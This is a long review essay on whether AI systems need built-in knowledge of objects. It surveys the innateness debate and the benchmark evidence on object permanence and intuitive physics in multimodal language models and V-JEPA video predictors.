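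cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus proposes ten things that AI might need from the start. They include representations of objects, of paths and obstacles, of individuals that endure over time, and of causes.

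He thinks a system with the right starting set could learn many other skills. For instance, people probably learn to look ahead in board games by combining what they know about time, causes, other people's intentions, and costs and benefits. AlphaGo Zero's programmers had to supply its search method, and the program could not transfer what it had learned to a different game.

Marcus also argues for building in some knowledge that a system could learn, because learning it can be dangerous. A young ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn about falling by trial and error, and a robot might be safer if it left the factory already able to walk. This is a good practical argument for some robots, but it doesn't show that general intelligence requires innate knowledge.

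Luo and colleagues use the idea of a foundation to explain two weaknesses of language models. The models often fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Their success at hard tasks can also disappear when a small detail changes. A child learns that spreading out a row of coins does not change how many there are, and learns arithmetic later, but a language model is trained on simple and advanced material together. On this account, the model can learn an advanced skill without the simple one it depends on, which leaves the advanced skill fragile.

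But the order in which children acquire abilities doesn't show that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Most children crawl before they talk, though talking doesn't require crawling. One of the paper's own examples also counts against a strict dependence. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came close to human performance on understanding intentions, which children typically develop at six or seven. Yet it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do at three.

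Luo and his co-authors could reply that the model's grasp of intentions was fragile. To test that, researchers would have to give a model the missing simple ability and see whether its advanced ability became more reliable. Finding that models with better basic abilities also have better advanced ones would be weaker evidence, since a larger or better-trained model might be better at both for unrelated reasons.

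### Comparing machines with people

The third argument comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which the AI researcher François Chollet sought a better way to measure progress towards general intelligence. He observes that developers can get a high score on almost any known task without making a system more intelligent, either by programming in the solution or by supplying enough training data to cover nearly every situation. With unlimited data, even a program that just looks up the most similar past situation in a table could play a video game well.

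Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

The full formula also gives more weight to tasks that people value, and it averages over the different courses of training a system might go through. Its terms come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it:

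- **Priors** are the share of the shortest successful solution that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives during training and did not already have.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much the solution needed in the test differs from the simplest one that would have worked in training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, so the top of the fraction is 0.4 for both. System A starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, while System B starts with priors of 0.3 and needs experience of 0.1. Dividing by priors plus experience gives both a score of 1. Dividing by experience alone would give A about 1.3 and B 4, so B would seem three times as intelligent only because it started with more relevant knowledge.

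Chollet says the formula can apply to systems with different priors, so a tester could in principle measure each system's priors and correct for them. But fully measuring what a person or a large network knows in advance is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The tester can then ignore priors and compare how much experience each system needs.

People can't set aside what they were born with, so a test they take has to assume human priors. Chollet uses core knowledge as the best available list of these priors, though he accepts that psychologists have not settled the list. The test should leave out anything people learn later, such as words or the meaning of an arrow. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles this way.

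This argument is about testing and doesn't imply that machines lack core knowledge. It applies equally to a machine that knows too much, since extra priors about the task would give it an unfair advantage over people. Priors are in the formula's denominator, so adding them lowers the score unless they help the system reach more skill or need less experience.

Chollet separately recommends that designers of general AI "hard-code" core knowledge, arguing that inborn assumptions allow people to learn so efficiently. This is the argument from data again. The tests do not require hard-coding. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe core knowledge as something children acquire, typically before the age of four, and provide public training puzzles from which a system can learn it.

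This definition is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. He also thinks that human intelligence is quite specialised. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. So human priors are a sensible standard for humanlike intelligence, but they might be the wrong standard for a system meant to do things people can't.

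### The case for leaving it to learning

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) bases the case against built-in knowledge on 70 years of AI research. In computer chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, then replaced these with neural networks that learn what to look for.

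In each case, Sutton says, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then stalled, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook the knowledge-based ones. He argues that this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, encoding knowledge takes researchers' time away from general methods, and the encoded knowledge complicates systems in ways that make it harder for them to benefit from more computing.

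Another reason Sutton advises against building in ideas about space and objects is that he thinks the world is too complex for designers to describe. He wants "AI agents that can discover like we can". The grating is a small example of his worry. A designer who writes down "objects don't pass through barriers" will soon need exceptions for water, smoke and holes, while a system that learns well could find the exceptions itself.

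This is strong evidence against writing detailed rules by hand, but weaker evidence against building in general structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution builds in an assumption about space, that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, yet Sutton also lists space and symmetries among the things to leave out. His examples from games are also limited, because a Go program can play itself as often as its owners can pay for, while a robot can't break a million glasses to learn how they fall. Videos of falling glasses are easy to get, though, so the importance of this limitation depends largely on how much a robot can learn by watching objects instead of handling them.

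In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) replied to Lake and his co-authors. They accept that humanlike intelligence needs rich internal models and that prior knowledge, including knowledge of physical laws, must guide learning. But they want systems to build these models for themselves. They argue that physics is unusually easy to build in because scientists have already worked it out. Nobody has a comparable theory of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating, and a general system would have to handle all of them.

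Botvinick and colleagues also question whether built-in knowledge saves data. Lake and two colleagues had earlier made a program that could learn a new handwritten character from a single example, partly because its designers had built in the knowledge that people write characters in strokes. A DeepMind network could also produce new versions of a character after seeing it once, but only after training on many others, and Lake's group considered that a weakness. Botvinick and colleagues reply that the designers drew on their own long experience when they thought of using strokes, so the stroke program depended on its designers' "pretraining". The DeepMind network also had the advantage that it could be applied to faces without any change.

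The DeepMind group's reply counts against the idea that building in knowledge by hand takes no effort. But once people have acquired some knowledge, putting it into a machine can still take less effort than having the machine learn it again. The group also favours some built-in assumptions, as long as they are "highly generic". One of its examples is a network designed to learn how physical systems behave, which could handle numbers of objects it had never seen. A network that can do that already has the division of the world into objects built into its design.

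### What evolution can pass on

Evidence from biology seems to support the case for innate knowledge. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that colts walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that AI researchers should take more interest in how brains are wired at birth.

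But Zador also shows that the genome is too small to list all the brain's connections. The human genome has about three billion letters, which can store at most about one gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 in total. Specifying the target of each connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly half a million times more than the genome can store. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador suggests that this limit may be useful because it favours rules that work in many situations.

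This is a problem for the idea that infants inherit a detailed picture of the world, but not much of one for core knowledge, whose principles are few and simple to state. No one yet knows how rules for connecting neurons could produce an expectation that hidden objects persist.

Another of Zador's points supports the side that favours learning. He describes evolution as a very slow way of extracting regularities from data, using the lives of countless animals. Training a network on enormous amounts of data takes the place of both evolution and individual learning. On this view, comparing a network's training data with what one child has seen is misleading, because the child also inherits the results of evolution.

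Marcus had already called this kind of argument weak because, if evolution counts as learning, the word covers everything that either side believes in. He describes evolution as a way of building machines that contain prior knowledge. But the disagreement is partly about words. Under either description, an engineer can train one network at great expense and then copy it, so that every copy starts with what the first one learned. Animals can't copy what they learn in this way, and an animal that has to learn everything after birth may die before it finishes. Natural selection can therefore favor built-in knowledge for a reason that often doesn't apply to engineered systems.

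### LeCun's position

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that current AI systems badly need to understand the physical world, but that they should learn to do so by observing it. In a 2017 debate, the philosopher David Chalmers asked him about Marcus's list of ten candidates for innate knowledge. According to Marcus, LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate.

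LeCun has since left Meta, where he was a chief scientist, to develop world models at a start-up called AMI. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July he explained this decision and described large language models as a dead end. 蒋 (2026) reports his reasoning in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese feature on world models: LeCun cannot imagine a real agent that can't predict the results of its own actions, and he thinks the way to give AI this ability is to let it learn how the world works by watching.

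The feature gives an example of what learning from words alone might miss. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model produced sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, apparently because it had learned descriptions of journeys without learning a usable map.

LeCun told a computer-vision conference in September 2026 that predicting pixels is the wrong goal for networks that learn by watching, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He prefers networks that predict more abstract features of a scene, as Meta's V-JEPA models do. That choice of training objective is itself a prior. His early work on convolution built a prior into the architecture, and Marcus quotes him as writing in 1989 that networks generalise better as designers build in more knowledge.

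LeCun's more recent view of built-in knowledge is closer to Sutton's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, accepts the bitter lesson. It gives the example of protein folding. As computing power grows, designers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, though the system still benefits from concentrating on proteins. The paper also sets goals for AI beyond the range of human tasks, which weakens the case for starting every AI system from human priors.

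Some researchers doubt that world models will deliver what LeCun hopes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told an interviewer that "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks. 蒋 reports that she thinks it is still unclear what such a model should represent, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

### Where the sides differ

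The main positions don't divide neatly into two camps.

| Position | Why object knowledge matters | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | It supports fast, humanlike learning | Either learning or design |
| Marcus | Other skills may build on it | Mostly design, though how much is an open question |
| Chollet | It makes learning efficient and is the shared basis for fair tests | Design |
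| Luo and colleagues | It makes advanced skills reliable | Training data made for the purpose |
| Botvinick and colleagues | It forms part of a rich internal model | Learning, helped by generic structure |
| LeCun | An agent needs it to predict the results of its actions | Learning by observation |
| Sutton | It is one of many things an agent should be able to discover | Search and learning |

The researchers in the table disagree about how specific an agent's built-in priors should be. None of them argues that a capable agent could do without any grasp of objects, or proposes a learner with no priors. Botvinick's group would build in a general way of representing things and their relations, while Marcus and Chollet would include specific assumptions, such as that individual objects persist. A fair test would compare two networks that represent separate objects, only one of which has a built-in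 assumption that they persist.

They also disagree about data. If a system can get as much relevant experience as it needs, learning from fewer examples, as in the sample-size example, may not justify the risk of building in something false. Learning from fewer examples matters much more when experience is scarce, slow or dangerous to collect, as it often is for robots. Sutton expects general methods to do best as computing gets cheaper, but cheaper computing helps only if there is enough data to learn from.

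Finally, they differ on how much general intelligence has to resemble ours. Zador argues that what people call general intelligence is a narrow set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a brainlike structure will match them. If he is right, evidence about infants and chicks is a useful guide for engineers. If other designs can reach the same abilities, that evidence shows only one way of acquiring object knowledge, and engineers could use another.

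## Do models that answer questions about images grasp objects?

Researchers can ask a multimodal language model where a ball went, which they can't do with an infant. The answer is easy to score but hard to interpret, because besides knowing how objects behave, the model has to recognize what is in the picture, understand the question and answer in the required form. An error at any of these steps lowers the score as much as a missing concept would.

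### A test modelled on child psychology

The largest test of this kind is CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about images and videos. Li, Gao and colleagues tested 230 models on them, from small open ones to commercial systems such as GPT-4o, in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025). The questions cover twelve abilities, grouped by the stage at which Piaget thought children acquire them. Permanence, continuity and boundary (seeing where one object ends and the next begins) belong to the first stage. Intuitive physics and perspective-taking (working out what someone else can see) come later, and tool use belongs to the last stage. The list is much broader than core knowledge in Spelke's sense, which doesn't include abilities like tool use.

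For permanence, a typical question comes with a video in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then moves the cups around. The model has to say where the ball is. Li and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question several times with the options in a different order, and averaged the results, so a model gained nothing by always favouring the first option. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

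| | Permanence | Continuity | Boundary | Intuitive physics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.1 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.8 | 96.9 |
| o1 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 98.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.2 | 60.8 | 82.9 | 52.4 | 95.5 |
| InternVL3-78B, reasoning mode | 74.1 | 61.3 | 81.2 | 57.0 | 91.6 |

All four models did about as well as people at tool use, or better, and came fairly close on boundaries. On permanence they were 14 to 56 points behind. The questions had two to four options, so guessing would score between 25 and 50 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have done no better than that. It may also have lost points for answers such as "can't tell", because the team marked an answer wrong if it didn't match one of the options, whereas a guess would sometimes be right.

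InternVL3's 74.1, the apparent exception, is weak evidence that one model had nearly caught up, because it comes from a strange set of results. Li and colleagues give detailed scores for 30 models. Seven of them, including both versions of InternVL3-78B, scored between 24 and 35 on understanding people's intentions, while every other model scored above 50. Most of the seven also scored far higher than the other models on perspective-taking. The seven may have an unusual mix of abilities, or some of their scores may be listed under the wrong headings.

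The cups also make the test harder than the infant experiments on hidden objects. Li and colleagues made it harder deliberately, because they were testing systems with the knowledge of educated adults. But a person who loses track of the cups still knows that the ball is under one of them. A model that names the wrong cup may also have lost track, or it may not represent the hidden ball at all, and we can't tell which from its score.

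### Size, and how the abilities hang together

Li and colleagues also tested whether larger models do better. The open models in their test had between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each ability, the team fitted a straight line relating score to model size. Scores on seven of the nine abilities from the earlier stages, including permanence and continuity, rose significantly less with size than scores on the three most advanced abilities. Scores on perspective-taking fell as size increased. Li and colleagues conclude that models can't acquire core abilities through scaling alone.

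That conclusion goes further than the result. A score that rises slowly is still rising. The models also came from many laboratories and differed in their training data and design as well as their size, so the lines don't show what would happen if someone enlarged one model and changed nothing else. And for permanence many of the models provide almost no information. Eighty-five of them accept only one image at a time, and fewer than ten of the permanence questions can be asked with a single image. (The overall trends were similar when the team analysed single-image, multi-image and video models separately.)

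Li and colleagues found only weak correlations between models' understanding of permanence, continuity or space and most of their more advanced abilities. If the advanced abilities rested on the basic ones, we would expect models that are good at permanence to be good at tool use and mechanical reasoning too. Li and colleagues take the weak correlations as a sign that models lack the scaffolding that supports later learning in children.

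Noisy measurement would produce the same pattern. If only a fraction r of the variation in a set of scores reflects real differences between models, and the rest is noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the fractions for the two abilities. Suppose that r is 0.4 for permanence and 0.9 for tool use. A true correlation of 0.6 would then show up as 0.36, which counts as weak. These values are invented, but a test in which some models are probably guessing could easily be that noisy.

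Other correlations in the paper suggest the opposite. Scores on most of the twelve abilities, including permanence, strongly predicted how well the same models did on 26 public tests of image understanding, though this may only be because better-trained models are better at most things.

The most encouraging result for the models was that their accuracy rose by more than 6 points on average when the prompt included a short description of the concept in question. Telling them to think step by step, offering them a $200 tip and threatening a penalty made little difference. Li and colleagues think that the description helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. It may also nearly give away some answers, for example by reminding the model that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them. Either way, the models could apply a concept once someone had stated it, so on some questions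 their problem was failing to use the concept without a reminder, which is less serious than lacking it.

### Altering the picture so that the answer flips

A model can also get a question right without understanding it, because the picture resembles others in its training data. To check for this, Li and colleagues altered the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the right answer was reversed, a method they call "concept hacking".

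One pair is about perceptual constancy, the understanding that things keep their size and shape when they look different from far away:

1. The ordinary picture shows a long bridge of constant width running out over the sea. It looks narrower in the distance, and the model has to say whether it really is. The right answer is no.
2. In the altered picture, the viewpoint and surroundings are the same, but the bridge really does taper. The question is the same too, and the right answer is now yes.
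3. The team compares the model's two answers.

There are four possible outcomes.

| Ordinary picture | Altered picture | Li and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the concept |
| Right | Wrong | It is using a shortcut, repeating the answer that usually goes with such pictures |
| Wrong | Right | It lacks the concept, and a false belief (that distant things really shrink) happens to fit the altered picture |
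| Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the concept |

GPT-4o used the shortcut on this pair. When shown the bridge that really tapers, it answered that "the converging lines of the bridge create an illusion of decreasing width", which is the textbook explanation of the ordinary picture.

Across the 45 pairs, most models did better than chance on both kinds of picture but worse than people. Some, including some of the largest and best models, did well on the ordinary pictures and worse than chance on the altered ones. Others showed the reverse. People did about equally well on both kinds, but almost no models did. The paper concludes that as models grow, they rely more on shortcuts or keep the same deficits, and don't come closer to understanding.

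A simpler explanation for both lopsided groups is that the models ignore the picture. The two questions in a pair are identical, so a model that always gives the same answer will get exactly one of them right. It will seem to be using a shortcut if it prefers the answer that fits ordinary scenes, and to hold a false belief about the world if it prefers the other answer. In either case, the result doesn't show whether the model has the concept.

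GPT-4o's mistake with the bridge could even come from too strong a prior. Bridges almost never taper, and the model relied on what it had learned about bridges and perspective despite contrary evidence in the picture. That is a serious fault in a system that has to deal with unusual scenes, but it is nearly the opposite of lacking expectations about the physical world.

Forty-five pairs are also too few to say much about any one model or concept. If a model gets 60 per cent of the altered pictures right, the 95 per cent margin of error is

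1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 45) ≈ 0.14,

so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 pairs. Spread evenly over twelve abilities, 45 pairs come to fewer than four for each, and testing more models doesn't help, since they all see the same pictures. Li and colleagues accept that the method is hard to scale up, because people have to prepare each pair with care. The experiment is good evidence that many models in 2025 gave stock answers to altered pictures. It is thin evidence about permanence.

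The same design would test object permanence better with video. In a minimal video pair, two clips are as alike as possible except for the one event that changes the answer. Both might show a ball going under a cup, but in one a hand takes the ball out before the cup moves. The question for both is whether the ball is under the cup at the end. If a model gets credit only when it answers both correctly, one that always says yes scores zero, and one that guesses at random averages 25 per cent. To pass, a model would have to notice what happened and then keep track of the ball's location while it was hidden.

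### Can the models see what they are asked about?

A model that can't make out the cups in an image will fail a test of object permanence regardless of what it knows about hidden objects. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) addressed this by first asking questions that anyone who can see the picture should get right. They showed five models 100 photographs of small towers of coloured blocks and asked for the background colour, then the colours of the blocks from top to bottom, and finally whether the tower was stable.

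The models answered the question about the background almost perfectly. Only GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did well at naming the blocks in order, and only they scored above chance on stability. Both were just slightly above it, and for Claude 3 Opus the difference wasn't statistically significant. People scored only 65.6 per cent. Judging whether a tower will fall is outside core knowledge, so the order of the questions is more useful here than the final score. The three weaker models couldn't reliably report what the tower looked like, so we can't infer anything about their understanding of physics from a wrong answer about stability.

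In another experiment, the team showed the models drawings of two colliding balls, with arrows for their paths. Most couldn't work out which way the balls were moving, although the prompt explained the arrows. One model, Fuyu, always gave the colour of the white background as pink, probably because the prompt mentioned a pink gate. GPT-4V answered 100 out of 100 every time it was asked how far it agreed that ball B would have gone through the gate if ball A hadn't been there. Such answers can't show whether a model understands contact.

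The models in that study are now old, but some newer ones also have trouble with simple visual tasks. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 puzzles that need very little language, each with a still image. The tasks include spotting the odd one out, following one line through a tangle and imagining a solid shape from another side. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent, while adults scored 94.1. In a pilot study, the model was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. On the odd-one-out puzzles, adults scored 87.5 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 56.3, GPT-5.2 9.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 zero.

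BabyVision's visual tracking tasks involve following lines in a still picture. Nothing in the benchmark goes out of sight and comes back, so it doesn't test object permanence. It bears on object knowledge only indirectly. A model that loses track of a line where it crosses another may well lose track of a cup where it crosses another cup, and this would lower its score on a test like CoreCognition even if the model understood object permanence.

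*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) provides more recent evidence about why models fail. It uses 522 questions about photographs and videos, each requiring some inference beyond what the picture shows. Of these, 58 are about things that are hidden or can't be seen. People answered 93.1 per cent of the questions correctly, while GPT-6-astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6 per cent correctly. Its score fell to 6.6 per cent without the pictures, so it was clearly using them.

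The team sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. About 53 per cent were errors of perception, such as misjudging which way someone was facing. Another 41 per cent came from missing or misreading something the scene only implied, and 5 per cent from bad reasoning about facts the model had right. One question showed a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air and asked what would have to happen before it could move by itself. The model GPT-6-sol replied that the robot needed power and a program for its motors.

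These percentages are rough because another model, Claude Opus 5, sorted the wrong answers, working from the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer. Someone who says that the robot needs power may not have noticed that it is upside down, or may have noticed and not thought it mattered, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

Two further experiments by Guo and colleagues show more directly that models often fail because they miss visual information. In the first, which varied how many frames of each video the models received, GPT-6-astra scored almost 18 points higher with up to 500 frames than with 10. In the second, the team ran some of the models inside software that let them inspect the material again, for instance by cropping and zooming. This raised Claude Opus 5's score on a subset of 388 questions from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent, which suggests that the model probably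 already had much of the relevant knowledge.

Models often treat two things that overlap in a photograph as if they were next to each other in space, and the chance to look again hardly reduced this kind of error. Shown a group of performers on a stage, GPT-6-astra said that two actors in white were touching actors in red and gold, when they were standing apart. Across four combinations of model and software, looking again reduced errors about size and fit from 137 to 105 and missed clues from 154 to 110, but overlap errors only from 102 to 101. Guo and colleagues point out that zooming in on a flat image can't recover the depth it has lost.

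People usually answer correctly from the same flat photographs. They see the actors as solid bodies, each in a definite place, with one partly hidden behind another, which is close to what Spelke means by an object representation. Weak perception does explain most of the models' errors in these tests. But perceiving a scene as separate bodies in space is itself part of what infants seem to do early, and looking again helped the models least with this.

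### The format of the questions

Requiring an answer in words can also hide what a model can do. Chen and colleagues noticed that people often solve BabyVision's puzzles by drawing, such as by tracing the path through a maze. So they adapted 280 of the puzzles for programs that produce images or video, and asked the programs to mark the solution on the picture. The programs weren't reliable overall, but they showed some promise at following lines and spotting small differences, where models that answer in text are weak.

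*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six tasks from a project that has tested 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, visual patterns, other people's beliefs and mental rotation, which requires telling a rotated shape from its mirror image. None of them involves hidden objects. Larger models were generally more accurate, and the best did very well on mathematics and vocabulary, but every model was close to chance on mental rotation.

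Tan and colleagues shrank all images to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the length of the models' answers, with a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) for the commercial models. The strongest models might have done better at rotation with looser limits. But the same limits applied to the tasks they did well on, so the limits can't fully explain the uneven results. The models also did better with solid shapes than with flat ones, while children showed the opposite pattern.

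### Do newer models do better?

Scores on BabyVision have risen as laboratories released larger and better-trained models, which suggests that scaling does help with basic abilities. According to second-hand reports, laboratories reached about 76 to 82 per cent later in 2026. If those figures are right, the gap with adults shrank from 44 points to between 12 and 18 within a year.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* is a better basis for comparison, because one team tested older and newer models in the same way.

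| Series | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 23.5 (version 4.8) | 44.6 (version 5.5) |
| GPT sol | 30.0 (version 5.6) | 46.6 (version 6.1) |
| Gemini flash | 32.6 (version 3.5) | 41.6 (version 3.8) |
| GPT luna | 21.6 (version 5.6) | 21.0 (version 6) |

Three of these four series improved by 9 to 21 points, and the fourth didn't improve. Guo and colleagues' own results therefore don't fit well with their suggestion that this ability hasn't kept up with progress in AI, though they are right that the models still do much worse than people.

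Size alone may explain little of the improvement. Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba (2026) describes as its largest model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, scored 33.0 per cent. The smaller Qwen3.8-flash scored 30.9 per cent, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help either, and it lowered the score on some types of question. Li and colleagues could therefore still be right that adding parameters does little for basic abilities. If so, the newer models must have gained from something else, such as different training data or methods, but laboratories rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell what it was.

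Much less is known about object permanence in the newer models. Of the five tests in this section, only CoreCognition has a set of questions about it, and the models Li and colleagues tested are from mid-2025 or earlier. The closest test of newer models is a group of 58 questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* about hidden and invisible things. GPT-6-astra got 60 per cent of these right at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 flash each got about 40 per cent.

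But many of the questions in that group are about things other than hidden objects, such as weight, friction and forces. For one question, GPT-6-astra had to pick which of several hot-air balloons on the ground still needed the most inflating, and it chose the wrong one. An infant who expects a ball to stay behind a screen couldn't answer that question either. A direct test of permanence would have to hide an object and check whether the model still represents it. Researchers can do that without asking a question, by measuring how much a video predictor's error rises when the object fails to reappear.

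## Do models that predict video expect objects to persist?

The best-known results on whether video predictors expect objects to persist come from Meta's V-JEPA models. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported that V-JEPA learned to tell possible events from impossible ones by watching ordinary video. They concluded that machines don't need built-in core knowledge. Later tests have weakened their evidence, but some of it still holds.

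### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA trains on clips of everyday activity such as cooking and sport. Each training step works like this:

1. The program takes 16 frames covering three seconds and cuts them into 1,568 patches, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep.
2. It hides several large blocks of the picture. Each block stays hidden in the same place for the whole clip.
3. The encoder turns the visible patches into features, which are lists of numbers.
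4. From these, the predictor infers the features of the hidden patches.
5. A second copy of the encoder processes the clip with nothing hidden. Its features for the hidden patches serve as the correct answers.
6. The program measures the difference between the inferred features and the correct ones, and adjusts the encoder and predictor to make it smaller.

The second copy changes only slowly. After each step, its parameters become

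new copy = m × old copy + (1 − m) × encoder,

where m starts at 0.998, so the copy moves only 0.2 per cent of the way towards the encoder. This helps to prevent a failure called collapse. If the encoder gave every patch the same features, the predictor could always be right without having learned anything, and targets that change slowly make it harder for training to drift into that state.

V-JEPA predicts features rather than pixels, so its encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The training uses no object labels or outlines, and the network has no slots for objects.

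### Scoring surprise

To test V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues gave it the first few frames of a window, had it infer the features of the remaining frames, and compared these with the features of what the video went on to show. They then moved the window along by two frames and repeated the process, and averaged the errors over the video. The score for a matched pair of videos resembles the one for PLATO, without the division by the total:

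S = average error on the impossible video − average error on the possible video.

The model is right about the pair if S is positive, so guessing would be right half the time.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen then drops. In the possible video the ball is there, and in the impossible one it has gone. With four windows, the errors might be:

| | Ball rolls in | Ball hidden | Screen drops | Afterwards | Average |
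|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible video | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Impossible video | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Here S is 0.03, which counts as correct. But bare floor can be easier to predict than a ball. If the last two errors on the impossible video had been 0.55 and 0.53, that video's average error would have been 0.53 and S would have been −0.01, which counts as a mistake.

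The real differences are even smaller. On one set of permanence videos, V-JEPA's errors averaged about 0.56 and S averaged 0.008. Errors varied by more than 0.008 between scenes, so the videos have to come in closely matched pairs. Garrido and colleagues got better results on single videos when they used the largest error in each video instead of the average. A positive S shows only that the model predicted one video better than the other. Xie and Alanwar dispute that it reflects any memory of the hidden object.

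### Three sets of impossible videos

Garrido and colleagues used three existing benchmarks. One of them, IntPhys, by Ronan Riochet and colleagues, uses simple computer-generated scenes to test permanence, continuity and shape constancy (objects don't change shape for no reason). Its videos come in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. In the permanence videos, each impossible clip joins the beginning of one possible clip to the end of the other while a screen hides the change, so one object can become two. The public development set has 120 videos for each principle, and a private test set has 3,600 for each.

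GRASP, also computer-generated, has about 4,000 videos covering ten principles, including gravity, support and collision. It was designed for models to judge each video alone, so the pairs are less carefully matched, and even some untrained networks scored well above chance.

InfLevel has about 4,000 videos of real objects and tests permanence (which its designers call continuity), solidity and gravity. For solidity and gravity, a model first has to watch a separate clip showing, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it couldn't use that clip.

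### What V-JEPA got right

The largest V-JEPA model in the study chose correctly in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. To see which principles it had learned, the team trained a smaller version five times on tutorial videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks of the same design. These are the average scores, in per cent, wherever training made a significant difference:

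| Benchmark | Principle | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel | Permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

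Training made no significant difference to performance on GRASP's tests of solidity, collision and colour constancy, or on InfLevel's tests of solidity and gravity. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and similar interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may have to handle objects to learn about them.

Spelke predicted that a learner relying on experience would master gravity and inertia first, whereas infants seem to expect solidity before they expect unsupported things to fall. V-JEPA's results on GRASP partly fit her prediction. It did better on support and gravity than on permanence and continuity, but it did worst of all five on inertia. Some of these tests may also be easier than others.

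The team also tested VideoMAEv2, which trains in a similar way but predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to identify the impossible video in each pair. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. This suggests that predicting features helps, but the models also differed in their training data, and Garrido and colleagues don't claim that the other kinds of model could never learn intuitive physics.

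V-JEPA needed surprisingly little variety in its training data. The full set of tutorials runs to about 15 years of video, but a version trained on only 128 hours scored above 70 per cent on every IntPhys principle. The amount of computing stayed the same, so it repeated those videos about 2,000 times. A small model with 115 million parameters scored above 85 per cent. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by only about 5 points. The choice of videos mattered more. A model trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

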